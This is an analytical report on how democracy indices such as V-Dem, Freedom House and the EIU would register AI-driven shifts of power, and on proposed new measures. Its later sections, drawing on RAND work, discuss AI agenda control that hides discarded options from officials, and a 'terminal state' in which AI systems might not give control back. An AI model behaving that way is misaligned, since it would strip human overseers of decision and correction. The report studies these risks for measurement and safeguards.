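Scenario A would probably be obvious at first, since even Forethought's imagined president faces protests and resignations. It would become harder to follow once the officials who might have talked to journalists had left. Scenario C would show up in statistics on wages and tax revenue, but these would not show whether leaders had begun to care less about what citizens wanted. Scenario B seems the easiest to miss, because officials seldom resign over a ministry's software purchase, and a reader of a new law cannot tell whether legislators or a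 supplier's AI chose its contents.

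## Which index questions would respond to an AI-driven shift of power

V-Dem's main questionnaire contains no question about AI. *Codebook* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2025) lists hundreds of indicators, from the voting age to the number of universities, and none has AI in its name. Experts could therefore record an AI-driven shift of power only under questions about other subjects, such as civil servants or parliamentary inquiries.

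The Digital Society Survey, a separate expert survey about the internet and social media run through V-Dem, does not mention AI either. The *Digital Society Survey Codebook* (Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues, 2026) includes questions about how often a government spreads false information on social media and how closely it monitors political posts. If AI made either activity cheaper, the ratings should get worse as long as experts noticed the results, even if they never learned which software the government used.

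A few of the survey's questions are more relevant to AI-driven shifts of power. Experts say whether the state regulates online content itself or leaves this to private companies. At one end of the scale, the state "off-loads all online content monitoring and regulation to private actors". This is a rare question about firms taking over a public task. Experts also say whether a government could block websites or shut down the internet, "independent of whether it actually does so in practice". Questions about what a government could do matter for AI because a leader could have an obedient AI workforce for years before giving it an illegal order. But none of these answers enters the EDI or the LDI, according to V-Dem's list of the indicators behind each index.

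### Scenario A: AI in place of officials

If a head of government replaced officials with AI systems that answered to the leader, the change would most directly affect V-Dem's indicator for "rigorous and impartial public administration". It is one of ten indicators of equality before the law and individual liberty, which together make up a third of the liberal component. In the earlier example, a tax office uses AI to check every firm but prosecutes only those that fund the opposition. An expert who knew about this should lower the rating for impartial administration, and probably also the rating for "transparent laws with predictable enforcement".

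But V-Dem's rating could rise at first, because AI systems that take no bribes and treat similar applications alike would make routine administration more impartial. Experts rate how an administration behaves, and these systems would behave well until the leader gave them a partisan order. The rating might therefore improve while the country was losing the officials who could have refused such an order.

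Indicators of oversight would probably give a better warning. V-Dem's index of legislative constraints measures whether the legislature and agencies such as an ombudsman are, in the words of Coppedge and colleagues, "capable of questioning, investigating, and exercising oversight over the executive". A parliament that cannot find out how the government's AI reaches its decisions has lost some of this capability. Two of the index's four indicators are especially relevant. They measure whether the legislature investigates the executive in practice and whether other bodies, such as inspectors or prosecutors, do so.

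Experts would have good reason to lower both ratings if ministers refused to let anyone examine the AI systems, but less reason if parliament held as many inquiries as before and understood less of what it learned.

The EDI could also fall if the leader's AI took over the election authority's work, because the authority's autonomy is one of the eight indicators of clean elections. But V-Dem repeats the clean elections score until the next election, so the fall might not appear for years.

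Freedom House asks whether elected leaders determine policy, and it lowered the United States' score on this question in 2025 partly because the president claimed to act alone. Its analysts could do the same to a country whose leader used AI to bypass the legislature. They could also lower that country's scores for due process, judicial independence or openness.

The EIU's analysts could lower a country's scores on checks and balances and on accountability between elections. But they also score whether the civil service can implement policy, and AI might raise that score. A country with a weak civil service could therefore gain about as much from more efficient administration as it lost from weaker accountability.

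Polity's score would respond to an AI-driven shift of power only if its rating of executive constraints changed. The index's narrow focus would be an advantage here, though its data stop in 2018.

### Scenario B: a supplier that shapes policy

The influence of a private firm whose AI drafts or filters policy is much harder to detect with these questionnaires, because they mostly cover what governments do. Coppedge and colleagues explain that the liberal model of democracy behind the LDI "judges the quality of democracy by the limits placed on government". A parliament that relies on the firm's drafts can still question ministers, and the courts can still overrule them. If the government respects these limits, experts have no obvious reason to lower their ratings on the liberal component.

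The elected officials index would not change, because it measures whether voters choose the chief executive and the legislature, directly or indirectly, and they still would. Coppedge and colleagues caution that this index is mainly useful for building other indices and is not necessarily an important element of democracy in its own right.

V-Dem's other democracy indices contain more relevant indicators. In the earlier example, an agency lets a firm's AI choose which public comments officials read. If trade unions and charities found that officials no longer considered their views, experts could lower the rating for consultation of civil society organisations, which counts towards the participatory democracy index. They could also lower the rating for how widely leaders consult before making decisions, which counts towards the deliberative index.

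The egalitarian index includes the indicator of how evenly socioeconomic groups share political power. It belongs to a sub-index on the question "How equal is access to power?", which covers the ability to put issues on the agenda and influence policy. No other part of V-Dem's five democracy indices comes closer to addressing who governs. But the indicator compares social classes. If one AI firm took influence from banks and other wealthy lobbyists, the rating could stay the same, because the rich as a group might have no more power than before.

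V-Dem also asks experts which groups support the regime, which of them matters most, and which group has the most power to affect whether the regime lasts. Experts could presumably use their answers to record that a government had come to depend on an AI company. None of these answers counts toward any of the five democracy indices.

Freedom House could register the shift in two questions, which ask whether elected leaders determine policy and whether forces outside politics dominate people's political choices. Scoring would be difficult because ministers would have approved every policy the firm's AI drafted. In Moldova, analysts left the score on the first question at 3 out of 4, although they named Plahotniuc as an influence on the government. A software supplier with no known political ambitions would probably worry analysts less.

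The EIU has the best question for this scenario, which is whether powerful domestic groups, such as economic or religious ones, hold significant political power parallel to democratic institutions. This would cover a firm that told ministers what to do, but it is less clear whether it would cover one that works inside the ministries under contract. The answer scale also has only three points. If a country already gets half a point because banks or churches have some influence, its score would not fall when an AI firm joined them unless EIU analysts decided that it deserved a zero.

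If the supplier were foreign, the EIU's question about foreign control, which carries a penalty, might also apply. Analysts would have to decide whether a government that rents its AI from a company abroad is under foreign control. Most would probably say no, because many governments already depend on foreign software.

Polity's coders rate how much others limit the chief executive. A president who could not govern without a particular company's AI would, if anything, face tighter limits, so the Polity score would not fall.

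### Scenario C: a state that needs its citizens less

If a state no longer depended on its citizens' work, taxes and military service, most of the evidence would lie outside the EDI and LDI. V-Dem has an indicator for the state's main source of revenue, which could show a shift from taxes on wages to taxes on AI companies. Other indicators cover participation in independent trade unions, the size of the groups that support the regime, and how evenly socioeconomic groups share power. Only the last of these is part of a democracy index, the egalitarian democracy index.

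V-Dem has a reasonable argument for leaving such indicators out. Coppedge and colleagues exclude possible causes of democracy, such as economic development, because they do not consider them part of democracy itself. If a state's dependence on its citizens helps to keep it democratic, that dependence is also a cause. The EDI and LDI should then stay level until the government begins to ignore voters or suppress protests. They would measure the current state of democracy correctly but give no warning that one of its causes was gone.

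The other indices would add little. Freedom House assesses whether employers exploit workers, but not whether a government would suffer if those workers went on strike. The EIU uses surveys of how much choice and control people feel they have over their lives. People who had lost their jobs to AI might report less control, but they might report more if the government paid everyone a generous income, even though they would then depend on the government. Polity has no component on the relationship between a state and its workforce.

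### Where the answers go

The table shows how the most relevant V-Dem indicators feed into the democracy index. The third column gives each indicator's share of the total weight in its sub-index, calculated from V-Dem's uniqueness scores with the same standard factor model as the earlier comparison of election indicators.

| Indicator | Scenario | Share of sub-index | Democracy index |
|---|---|---|---|
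| Impartial public administration | A | 8% of equality before the law | Liberal |
| Transparent laws, predictable enforcement | A | 11% of equality before the law | Liberal |
| Legislature investigates in practice | A | 38% of legislative constraints | Liberal |
| Executive oversight by other bodies | A | 26% of legislative constraints | Liberal |
| Autonomy of the election authority | A | 10% of clean elections | Electoral and all others |
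| Consultation of civil society organisations | B | 36% of civil society participation | Participatory |
| Range of consultation | B | 27% of deliberative component | Deliberative |
| Power distributed by socioeconomic position | B and C | 38% of equal access to power | Egalitarian |

Impartial administration has a small weight because it shares its sub-index with nine other indicators, including freedom of religion and freedom from forced labour. AI in a tax office would not affect most of these. A researcher studying scenario A could learn more from V-Dem's separate rule of law index, where impartial administration has the largest weight of the 14 indicators.

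V-Dem also publishes indices of presidentialism and neopatrimonial rule, which sound relevant to a leader who concentrates power. They draw largely on the same ratings of oversight and the courts as the LDI, so if several of these indices moved together, they would not independently confirm a change.

The next table shows how far the other three indices would move if the people who score them chose a slightly worse answer.

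| Index | Question | Scenario | Effect of a slightly worse answer | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom in the World | Elected leaders determine policy | A and B | −1 point | 1% |
| Freedom in the World | Outside forces do not dominate political choices | B | −1 point | 1% |
| EIU | No powerful groups parallel to democratic institutions | B | −0.07 | 0.7% |
| Polity | Constraints on the executive, level 7 to level 5 | A | −2 points | 10% |

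### How large the signal would be

Even if experts noticed a change and recorded it under the right question, the LDI might hardly move. The imaginary country from the earlier examples has an EDI of 0.774 and a liberal component, L, of 0.9. Coppedge and colleagues confirm that L is the plain average of three parts: equality before the law and individual liberty, judicial constraints, and legislative constraints. Suppose all three start at 0.9 and AI lowers one of them to 0.8. Then

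L = (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.8)/3 = 0.867

LDI = 0.25 × 0.666 + 0.25 × 0.867 + 0.5 × 0.666 × 0.867 = 0.672

The LDI falls by 0.019, from 0.691. V-Dem's 68% credibility interval for the American LDI in 2025 is 0.11 wide, more than five times the size of that fall.

If the imaginary country's intervals were equally wide and the errors in the two years were independent, a fall of this size would mean only about a 60% probability that the true level had fallen at all. Mechkova and colleagues warn that estimates can also shift slightly between releases because the experts change and the model uses random draws. A user who saw the LDI fall from 0.69 to 0.67 would be right to treat the drop as noise.

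The next table shows the effects of smaller and larger changes to the same country, each made separately. For the two changes to a single indicator, the calculation again uses a standard factor model and assumes that experts' ratings fall by one standard deviation, which is about the gap between an average country and one that does better than 84% of the others.

| Change | Fall in the LDI |
|---|---|
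| Impartial administration falls by one standard deviation | 0.003 |
| Legislative investigation falls by one standard deviation | 0.018 |
| One part of L falls from 0.9 to 0.8 | 0.019 |
| One part of L falls by 0.25, as legislative constraints did in the United States | 0.049 |
| One part of L falls from 0.9 to 0.4 | 0.097 |

A drop in experts' ratings of parliamentary investigations therefore lowers the LDI about five times as much as an equal drop in their ratings of impartial administration. If AI replaced a country's officials, and experts accurately recorded this as a large loss of impartiality while parliament kept working normally, the LDI would not show the loss.

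Even if one part of the liberal component (L) fell from 0.9 to 0.4, V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) would fall by less than the width of the uncertainty interval around the US score. The intervals for the two years would overlap, so by V-Dem's rule of thumb users could not be confident that anything had changed.

Changes are easier to see in the parts of L, which V-Dem publishes separately, than in the LDI. A fall of 0.1 in one part lowers the LDI by only 0.02. The parts' scores have their own uncertainty, but unchanged parts do not dilute them. Someone looking for scenario A should start with legislative constraints and the individual indicators, and someone looking for scenario C with the egalitarian index.

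### What experts can see

V-Dem depends on experts being able to find out how a country's institutions work. Coppedge and colleagues are optimistic that they can, because democracy is so public. They admit that a secretive regime may hide the true value of the goods a country produces, but argue that it "cannot disguise the existence of an election". Journalists, scholars and aid workers have reasons to watch how an election is run.

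The instructions that a ministry gives its AI systems are harder for outsiders to observe than an election, because they may exist only in a contract or a configuration file. An applicant who is refused a licence cannot tell from the refusal whether the software treats opposition supporters differently. Finding out would require comparing thousands of decisions, and the ministry may be the only one with the data.

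V-Dem's experts are mostly academics who specialize in subjects such as courts, parties or elections. An expert on legislatures may know every committee chair without knowing how a committee's software summarizes evidence. The people most likely to know are those who bought or built the system. V-Dem has good reasons to avoid recruiting people close to senior officials, but this excludes some of the best-informed people. The experts therefore have to rely on court cases, audits, leaks and the press.

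If none of these sources has reported the change, all the experts will miss it, and V-Dem's measurement model cannot correct an error they all share. Freedom House and the EIU have the same problem, since their analysts also work mainly from published sources. Freedom House's analysts could at least discuss what one of them had found, but one person's suspicion would seldom change a score, because the organisation expects analysts to point to actual events.

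Experts may also notice a change without agreeing on where to record it. Suppose they learn that a firm's AI drafts most of a country's laws. An expert on the legislature might lower the rating for parliamentary investigations, an expert on civil society the rating for consultation, and an expert on political equality the rating for the distribution of power. If only one of the five or so experts on each subject did this, each estimate would move too little to show a clear change. Experts on the same subject would be more likely to change their ratings together if the questionnaire specified which questions cover AI.

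### Years, countries and firms

All the indices that are still updated publish yearly scores. If a government handed its benefit decisions to an AI system in January 2027, V-Dem's experts would rate that year in early 2028, and users would see the result in March 2028, about 14 months after the change. This is fast enough for a slow process such as scenario C but slow for software, because a ministry could change a system's instructions several times between two ratings and restore the original ones before the experts assessed them.

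A change late in the year can also look smaller than it is. V-Dem's Steering Committee says that the scores describe the situation on 31 December, but according to the *Codebook*, most yearly values are averages over the days of the year. Some experts enter the exact date of a change. If they dated a fall of 0.1 to 1 October, the new level would apply to 92 of the year's 365 days, so that year's score would drop by only about 0.025 and the rest of the fall would appear the next year.

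The indices score individual countries, but an AI company may supply many governments at once. Coppedge and colleagues state that V-Dem does not measure democracy within corporations or at a global level. This boundary is sensible for a study of political institutions, but it means V-Dem does not add up one company's influence across countries.

If 40 governments came to depend on the same supplier and the LDI of each fell by 0.019, the fall in each country would be too small to distinguish from noise. The unweighted world average, which covers 179 countries, would fall by about 0.004. Each country would be rated by its own experts, so no one would be responsible for noticing that the countries had the same problem.

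A researcher with a list of the 40 governments could average their scores. If the experts' errors were independent, much of the noise would cancel out and the shared decline would be easier to see. The list would have to come from another source, since the indices do not record who supplies a government's software.

### Alarm about AI

Experts might also lower their ratings because they had read a lot about AI and democracy, even though nothing had changed in the country they rated. If alarm led them to mark down all three parts of L by only about 0.03 each, the imaginary country's LDI would fall by 0.019, the same amount as in the calculation above, where AI actually lowered one part by 0.1.

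These cases would look the same in the LDI alone. The separate parts would help if the alarm were general, because all three would fall a little instead of one falling a lot. But alarm about AI might well be specific. Experts who had read about biased algorithms would give impartial administration a lower score, and that score should also fall if biased algorithms were in use.

Experts' expectations about AI would probably bias their answers to broad questions the most. In the study by Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, the link between experts' pessimism about the world and their ratings was strongest for vague questions. An expert who expects AI to concentrate wealth could easily let this affect their rating of how evenly social classes share power today. There is less room for this in a specific question, such as whether parliament held an inquiry into the executive's conduct last year.

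Experts could also change how they interpret a question. Someone who rated impartial administration in 2015 was probably thinking of bribes and favouritism. If the same person later also counted opaque software, the rating could fall even though officials behaved as before and the software had been in use for ten years. The new rating might be more accurate, but the decline would be false, and V-Dem's model would treat it as real.

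Comparing countries would help distinguish a real change from experts' alarm about AI. If experts lowered scores as much for countries whose governments use little AI as for those whose governments rely on it, alarm would be the more likely explanation. If scores fell only in the countries that rely on it, a real change would be more likely, though alarm could still be the cause, because newspapers probably write most about AI in government where governments use it most.

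Freedom House requires analysts to base scores on actual events, which protects its scores from alarm about AI better than V-Dem's procedure does. An analyst could not deduct a point just because AI might let a president ignore the civil service. But the same rule would delay a lower score in a country where a president had already gained that ability and had not yet used it in public.

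## Proposals for measuring AI's effect on political power

Researchers who want to measure an AI-driven shift of power can either add questions about AI to an existing democracy index or build a separate measure. An existing index may already have a network of experts who could answer the new questions, but the questions might change how the index defines democracy. A separate measure could cover companies as well as countries, but its makers would have to start without a network of experts or past scores.

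### Extending an existing index

The Digital Society Survey is a precedent for adding a subject to V-Dem without changing the democracy scores. Mechkova and colleagues wrote 37 questions about politics on the internet. V-Dem let them use its survey system and its network of more than 4,000 scholars, and processed the answers with its usual measurement model. Experts rated every year since 2000, so the survey began with almost two decades of data. V-Dem's codebook lists a similar addition, the Varieties of Indoctrination Survey, which covers indoctrination in schools and the media.

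An AI module could work the same way. For scenario B, in which a firm's AI shapes policy, the module might include a question about how well a government could keep drafting laws and paying benefits if its main AI supplier withdrew. A score of 0 could mean that most of this work would stop, and a 4 that officials could continue with little delay. V-Dem's project managers have experience with such questions. V-Dem says they must make sure that people in different countries interpret the same question the same way.

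The module would need its own definitions. The Digital Society Survey counts unofficial agents, such as hackers who do "off-book" work for the state, as part of the government. It has no term for a company that influences the state from outside.

Finding experts would also be harder, because many political scientists follow social media but few know what software their government uses. Mechkova and colleagues strongly advise against using estimates based on three or fewer experts.

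Funding could also create a conflict of interest. Facebook paid for the first round of the Digital Society Survey, which covers social media, including Facebook. A company that paid for an AI module would have a more direct interest in the results, because experts would be rating its influence over governments. The company could not easily sway hundreds of anonymous experts, but it might influence which questions they were asked.

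### Keeping AI out of the democracy score

V-Dem could also include the new answers in the Liberal Democracy Index (LDI). Suppose it added "human control of government AI" as a fourth part of the liberal component. The imaginary country from the earlier examples scores 0.9 on the three existing parts. If it scored 0.6 on the new one, its liberal component would drop from 0.9 to 0.825 and its LDI from 0.69 to 0.65, although nothing in the country had changed. V-Dem could recalculate earlier years to avoid a false decline, but the LDI would still no longer measure the same thing as before.

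Researchers would also find it harder to study whether reliance on AI makes countries less democratic, because the score would already include that reliance.

It therefore seems best to ask about AI in a separate module and leave the index formulas unchanged, although fewer people would see the answers. Journalists who report a country's LDI, for example, seldom look at the Digital Society Survey.

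International IDEA (2026) builds its democracy indices from 155 indicators that other organisations developed, and it publishes scores for several attributes of democracy instead of one overall score. It could add data on AI without surveying anyone, but another organisation would have to collect the data first.

### The case for a separate measure

With a separate measure, researchers could track one company across many governments, or a ministry's software from month to month. They could also interview the engineers and procurement officers whom V-Dem would rarely recruit.

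*Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025), a separate index from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), compares AI policies and practices in 80 countries but is not designed to measure AI's effect on political power. A government could have excellent policies on privacy and transparency and still be unable to function without one supplier. Three newer proposals come closer to measuring AI's effect on power.

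### A pilot index of vulnerability

A pilot index published in 2026 scores 27 countries on how well protected they are against democratic backsliding that AI makes worse. Its developers argue that waiting for the damage to appear would be risky, because it may be harder to reverse than in the past. They therefore measure five conditions that could make a country vulnerable:

- economic inequality, including job losses and a state that depends less on income tax;
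- a polluted information environment, with synthetic content and targeted propaganda;
- elite defection, as AI concentrates wealth and breaks up existing alliances among elites;
- weak state capacity, when AI develops faster than governments can regulate it;
- polarization, which social media algorithms can increase.

The index uses 117 indicators, of which 29 concern AI and 88 concern the general health of democracy. To put them on a common scale, the developers use min-max normalization:

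score = 100 × (value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

A country's score therefore depends on which other countries are in the sample. If values run from 20 to 60, a country with a value of 40 scores 50. Adding a country with a value of 0 would raise that score to 67. The developers plan to include more countries, so existing scores could change even if the underlying values do not.

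The formula could also hide a worldwide change. If every country's value fell by 10 and the developers rescaled the new data in the same way, no score would change. An index meant to warn about AI should keep the endpoints of its scale fixed from year to year.

Missing data can distort the scores too. The developers average whatever indicators are available for a country, so a country with values of 80, 80 and 20 gets 60, but would get 80 if it didn't report the 20. They chose not to penalize gaps because the available data are limited, but this could favour secretive governments.

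### How much the pilot adds to democracy scores

Denmark has the highest score in the pilot, 86.2, and China the lowest, 28.6. The top ten are all liberal democracies. The developers included the 88 general indicators so that authoritarian states would score lower at the same level of AI capability, a choice they based partly on a conversation about an unpublished set of case studies. The ranking is therefore not evidence that liberal institutions protect countries against AI.

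Of the 117 indicators, 75% are general. If all had equal weight, and the average of the AI indicators varied as much between countries as the average of the general ones but was unrelated to it, the overall score would still have a correlation of about 0.95 with the general average. The pilot's actual weights are different, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the AI indicators could have little effect on the ranking.

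Individual countries give mixed evidence on whether the pilot repeats existing democracy scores. Denmark comes first both in the pilot and in a table of V-Dem's scores for 2025 in the encyclopedia entry *V-Dem Democracy Indices*. New Zealand is only 10th of 27 in the pilot, but the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) ranked it second in the world for 2024, behind Norway. If the pilot simply repeated the EIU's scores, New Zealand would be first or second. Its place is less surprising given that 13 countries score higher on representation in International IDEA (2025). A better test would be to calculate the ranking from the 29 AI indicators alone and compare it with a ranking by democracy scores.

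New Zealand's rank also depends heavily on the type of average. The pilot uses an arithmetic mean, but with a geometric mean, which penalizes low scores more, New Zealand drops to 19th because of its relatively low score for polarization.

The same reversal occurs with two imaginary countries, one scoring 85 in four areas and 40 in the fifth, and the other scoring 75 in all five. The first has the higher arithmetic mean, 76 against 75, but the lower geometric mean, 73 against 75. Neither mean is obviously right, as with V-Dem's choice between adding and multiplying. The developers found the ranking almost always robust to their other choices.

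Polarization is the lowest-scoring area for every country in the top two thirds of the ranking, but almost never for those in the bottom third. Polarization scores span only 32 points, compared with about 60 for the other areas, so they tend to be a country's lowest when its other scores are high. The pattern does not mean that Denmark is more polarized than China.

The pilot omits scenario A, in which a leader replaces officials with AI. Its developers acknowledge this and want to cover AI in the executive branch in future work. They also want to count benefits such as better public administration.

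### The AI Power Disparity Index

The proposed AI Power Disparity Index would measure how much power different groups have over one another, rather than score countries. It begins with four groups: the technology sector, governments, academia and civil society, which includes the general public. The index draws on a definition of power from Robert Dahl, who also described the institutions of polyarchy. In his definition, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do.

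The index would describe each relationship by six features. Suppose a technology company supplies the AI that a ministry uses to draft laws:

- the company's bases of power are its models, data, money and expertise;
- its means are the drafts it supplies and the threat to stop supplying them;
- the scope is the set of ministry decisions it can affect, such as which clauses go into a bill;
- the degree is how much it changes the probability of each decision;
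- the cost to the company is what it spends on influencing the ministry;
- the cost to the ministry is what it would lose by refusing, for example by having to find another supplier.

If the ministry would have had a 30% chance of including a clause on its own, and the company's draft raises this to 70%, the degree of influence is 40 percentage points. This is closer to de facto power than anything in the democracy indices, but it is very hard to measure because nobody can observe what the ministry would have done without the draft. Researchers might be able to estimate it when a ministry changes suppliers or loses its AI for a few weeks, if they can compare its decisions before and after.

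Power can run in both directions between any two groups, so four groups have 12 relationships. Each relationship has six features, so the index would need at least 72 assessments. If it divided the technology sector into ten companies, as its designers suggest it might, it would cover 13 actors and 156 relationships, and need at least 936 assessments.

So far the index is only a concept. Its designers follow a handbook that divides building an index into ten steps, and they have concentrated on the first, the theoretical framework. They have proposed example indicators but have not settled on a final list or published any scores.

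They recommend the Delphi method for the next steps. Experts from all four groups would answer questions anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and answer again, repeating the process until their views stopped changing. Anonymity should prevent famous participants from dominating the others, but some experts would still work for the companies whose power the index would measure. Repeated summaries could also lead participants to agree on a wrong answer, as the discussions at Freedom House could.

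Focusing on groups would help where democracy indices are weakest, because the proposed index could show that one company had gained influence over many governments at once. But it would not show the differences between those governments. If it treated all governments as one group, Denmark's reliance on a supplier and China's control over a supplier could cancel out.

The most relevant relationship for scenario C, in which the state needs its citizens less, is the public's power over the government. The framework could include the harm to a government from ignoring a general strike, but its examples for civil society concern civil society's influence on technology companies and universities.

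### Counting who can decide

Researchers at the American think tank RAND propose counting the groups that can settle a decision. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can determine the outcome whenever they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any single member would make it no longer decisive.

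In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten possible minimal coalitions. If all the members are human, all ten coalitions are too. If AI systems take over two of the seats, the three remaining people form the only all-human coalition. Of the other nine, six contain two people and one AI system, and three contain one person and both AI systems.

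| Seats held by AI | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The first AI member removes six of the ten all-human coalitions, even though people still hold 80% of the seats. Counting coalitions can therefore show a large change earlier than counting seats.

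Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their membership. In the table, the minimal size is always three and only the membership changes. If the committee instead abolished two seats and gave their work to software with no vote, any two of the three remaining people could decide, so the coalitions would be smaller but still entirely human. Moon and Boudreaux call the change in the table AI enfranchisement and the loss of seats human disenfranchisement.

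The coalition counts don't show how members vote, so researchers would need voting records as well as the rules. Suppose both AI systems always support the same side and each of the three people is equally likely to vote either way. The AI systems' side then wins unless all three people oppose it, so it wins 87.5% of the time. If the AI systems voted independently of each other, they would have no more influence than two human members, but the coalition counts would be the same.

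### Agenda control

The third way AI can erode human control is agenda control, which does not require AI to have a vote. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux calls it the subtlest of the three because people do not know about options that an AI system has left out.

In a hypothetical case, five human officials have to choose one of ten plans, and an AI system shortlists two. The officials vote freely, and all ten minimal coalitions consist only of humans, but they compare only one of the 45 possible pairs of plans. If most of the officials would have preferred a plan that the AI system dropped, no coalition among them can choose it. Anyone counting coalitions would miss this unless they considered all ten plans.

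This is a small-scale example of scenario B. A parliament could keep all its voting powers while a supplier's AI decides which bills it sees. Officials can let an AI shortlist plans without losing control, as long as they can ask for the discarded plans and have the time and knowledge to assess them.

### The terminal state

In Moon and Boudreaux's model, the erosion of human control ends when a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That coalition could be one AI system. Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to recover control: the AI systems might not give it back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complex.

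The terminal state can also arise without an AI decision-maker, because a president who decides everything and whose AI workforce obeys every order is a single minimal coalition. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic governance and the military. In scenario A, however, the president alone would satisfy a requirement that each deciding coalition include a person. Requiring several people who do not depend on one another would be safer.

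A jury that must be unanimous has only one minimal coalition, as a dictatorship does, but the jury's coalition includes all its members. The number of coalitions is therefore informative only together with their size and membership.

### Finding the data

Coalitions are easy to count in a committee with fixed seats and a voting rule. They are harder to count in a ministry, where a decision may pass through a dozen officials and several software systems, and no document lists who could have changed it. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system handles.

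An override rate, the share of an AI's recommendations that officials reject, is not enough to show how well they are checking the AI. Suppose officials reject 20 of 1,000 recommendations, a rate of 2%. If an audit finds that 25 recommendations were wrong and the officials caught 20 of them, they are checking the AI well. If it finds that 200 were wrong, they caught at most 10% and have probably stopped checking. Researchers therefore also need an independent review of a sample of the decisions.

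Governments hold most of these records and may refuse to share them, especially when a leader is using AI to escape oversight. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models might affect human decision-making, but an audit of a model cannot show how a particular ministry uses it.

### Comparing the three proposals

| | Pilot vulnerability index | AI Power Disparity Index | Moon and Boudreaux's metrics |
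|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Conditions that could help AI weaken democracy | Power of groups over one another | Who can settle a decision |
| Unit | Country | Pair of groups | Decision-making body |
| Data | 117 indicators | Not yet chosen | Decision rules and records |
| Progress | Scores for 27 countries | Framework | Mathematical model |
| Scenario A: AI replaces officials | Omitted | Visible only if the index separates the leader from the rest of government | Fewer people in the deciding coalitions |
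| Scenario B: a firm's AI shapes policy | Partly, through weak regulation | The technology sector's power over government | Visible if someone records the discarded options |
| Scenario C: the state needs citizens less | Inequality and reliance on income tax | The public's power over government, if included | Little change while people keep their votes |

The pilot is the only proposal with results, but it will be difficult to validate. The Kofi Annan Foundation's *Measuring Democracy at Risk* describes a yearly index of which elections are vulnerable to violence. Researchers can check such an index after each election by seeing whether violence occurred. To check the pilot, they would have to wait for AI to contribute to backsliding in some of the 27 countries and then separate AI's effect from other causes.

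Moon and Boudreaux's approach is easier to test on a small scale. Researchers could give some committees a full list of options and others an AI system's shortlist, then compare their choices. They could also include a few deliberately bad recommendations and count how many the members notice. These experiments would measure AI's effect on a committee under controlled conditions, but not its power in any real government.

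The coalition metrics seem the most promising for scenarios A and B, because they measure who can make decisions even when formal offices stay the same. They would add little in scenario C, where statistics on wages and tax revenue would be more useful.

V-Dem could use some of these ideas in an AI module before anyone finishes a new index. Its experts could not count coalitions in every ministry, but they could report whether officials are allowed to see the options an AI system rejected, and whether anyone outside the executive is allowed to inspect the system. Because both questions are specific, general alarm about AI would influence the experts' answers less, and researchers could check some of those answers against procurement contracts and audit reports.
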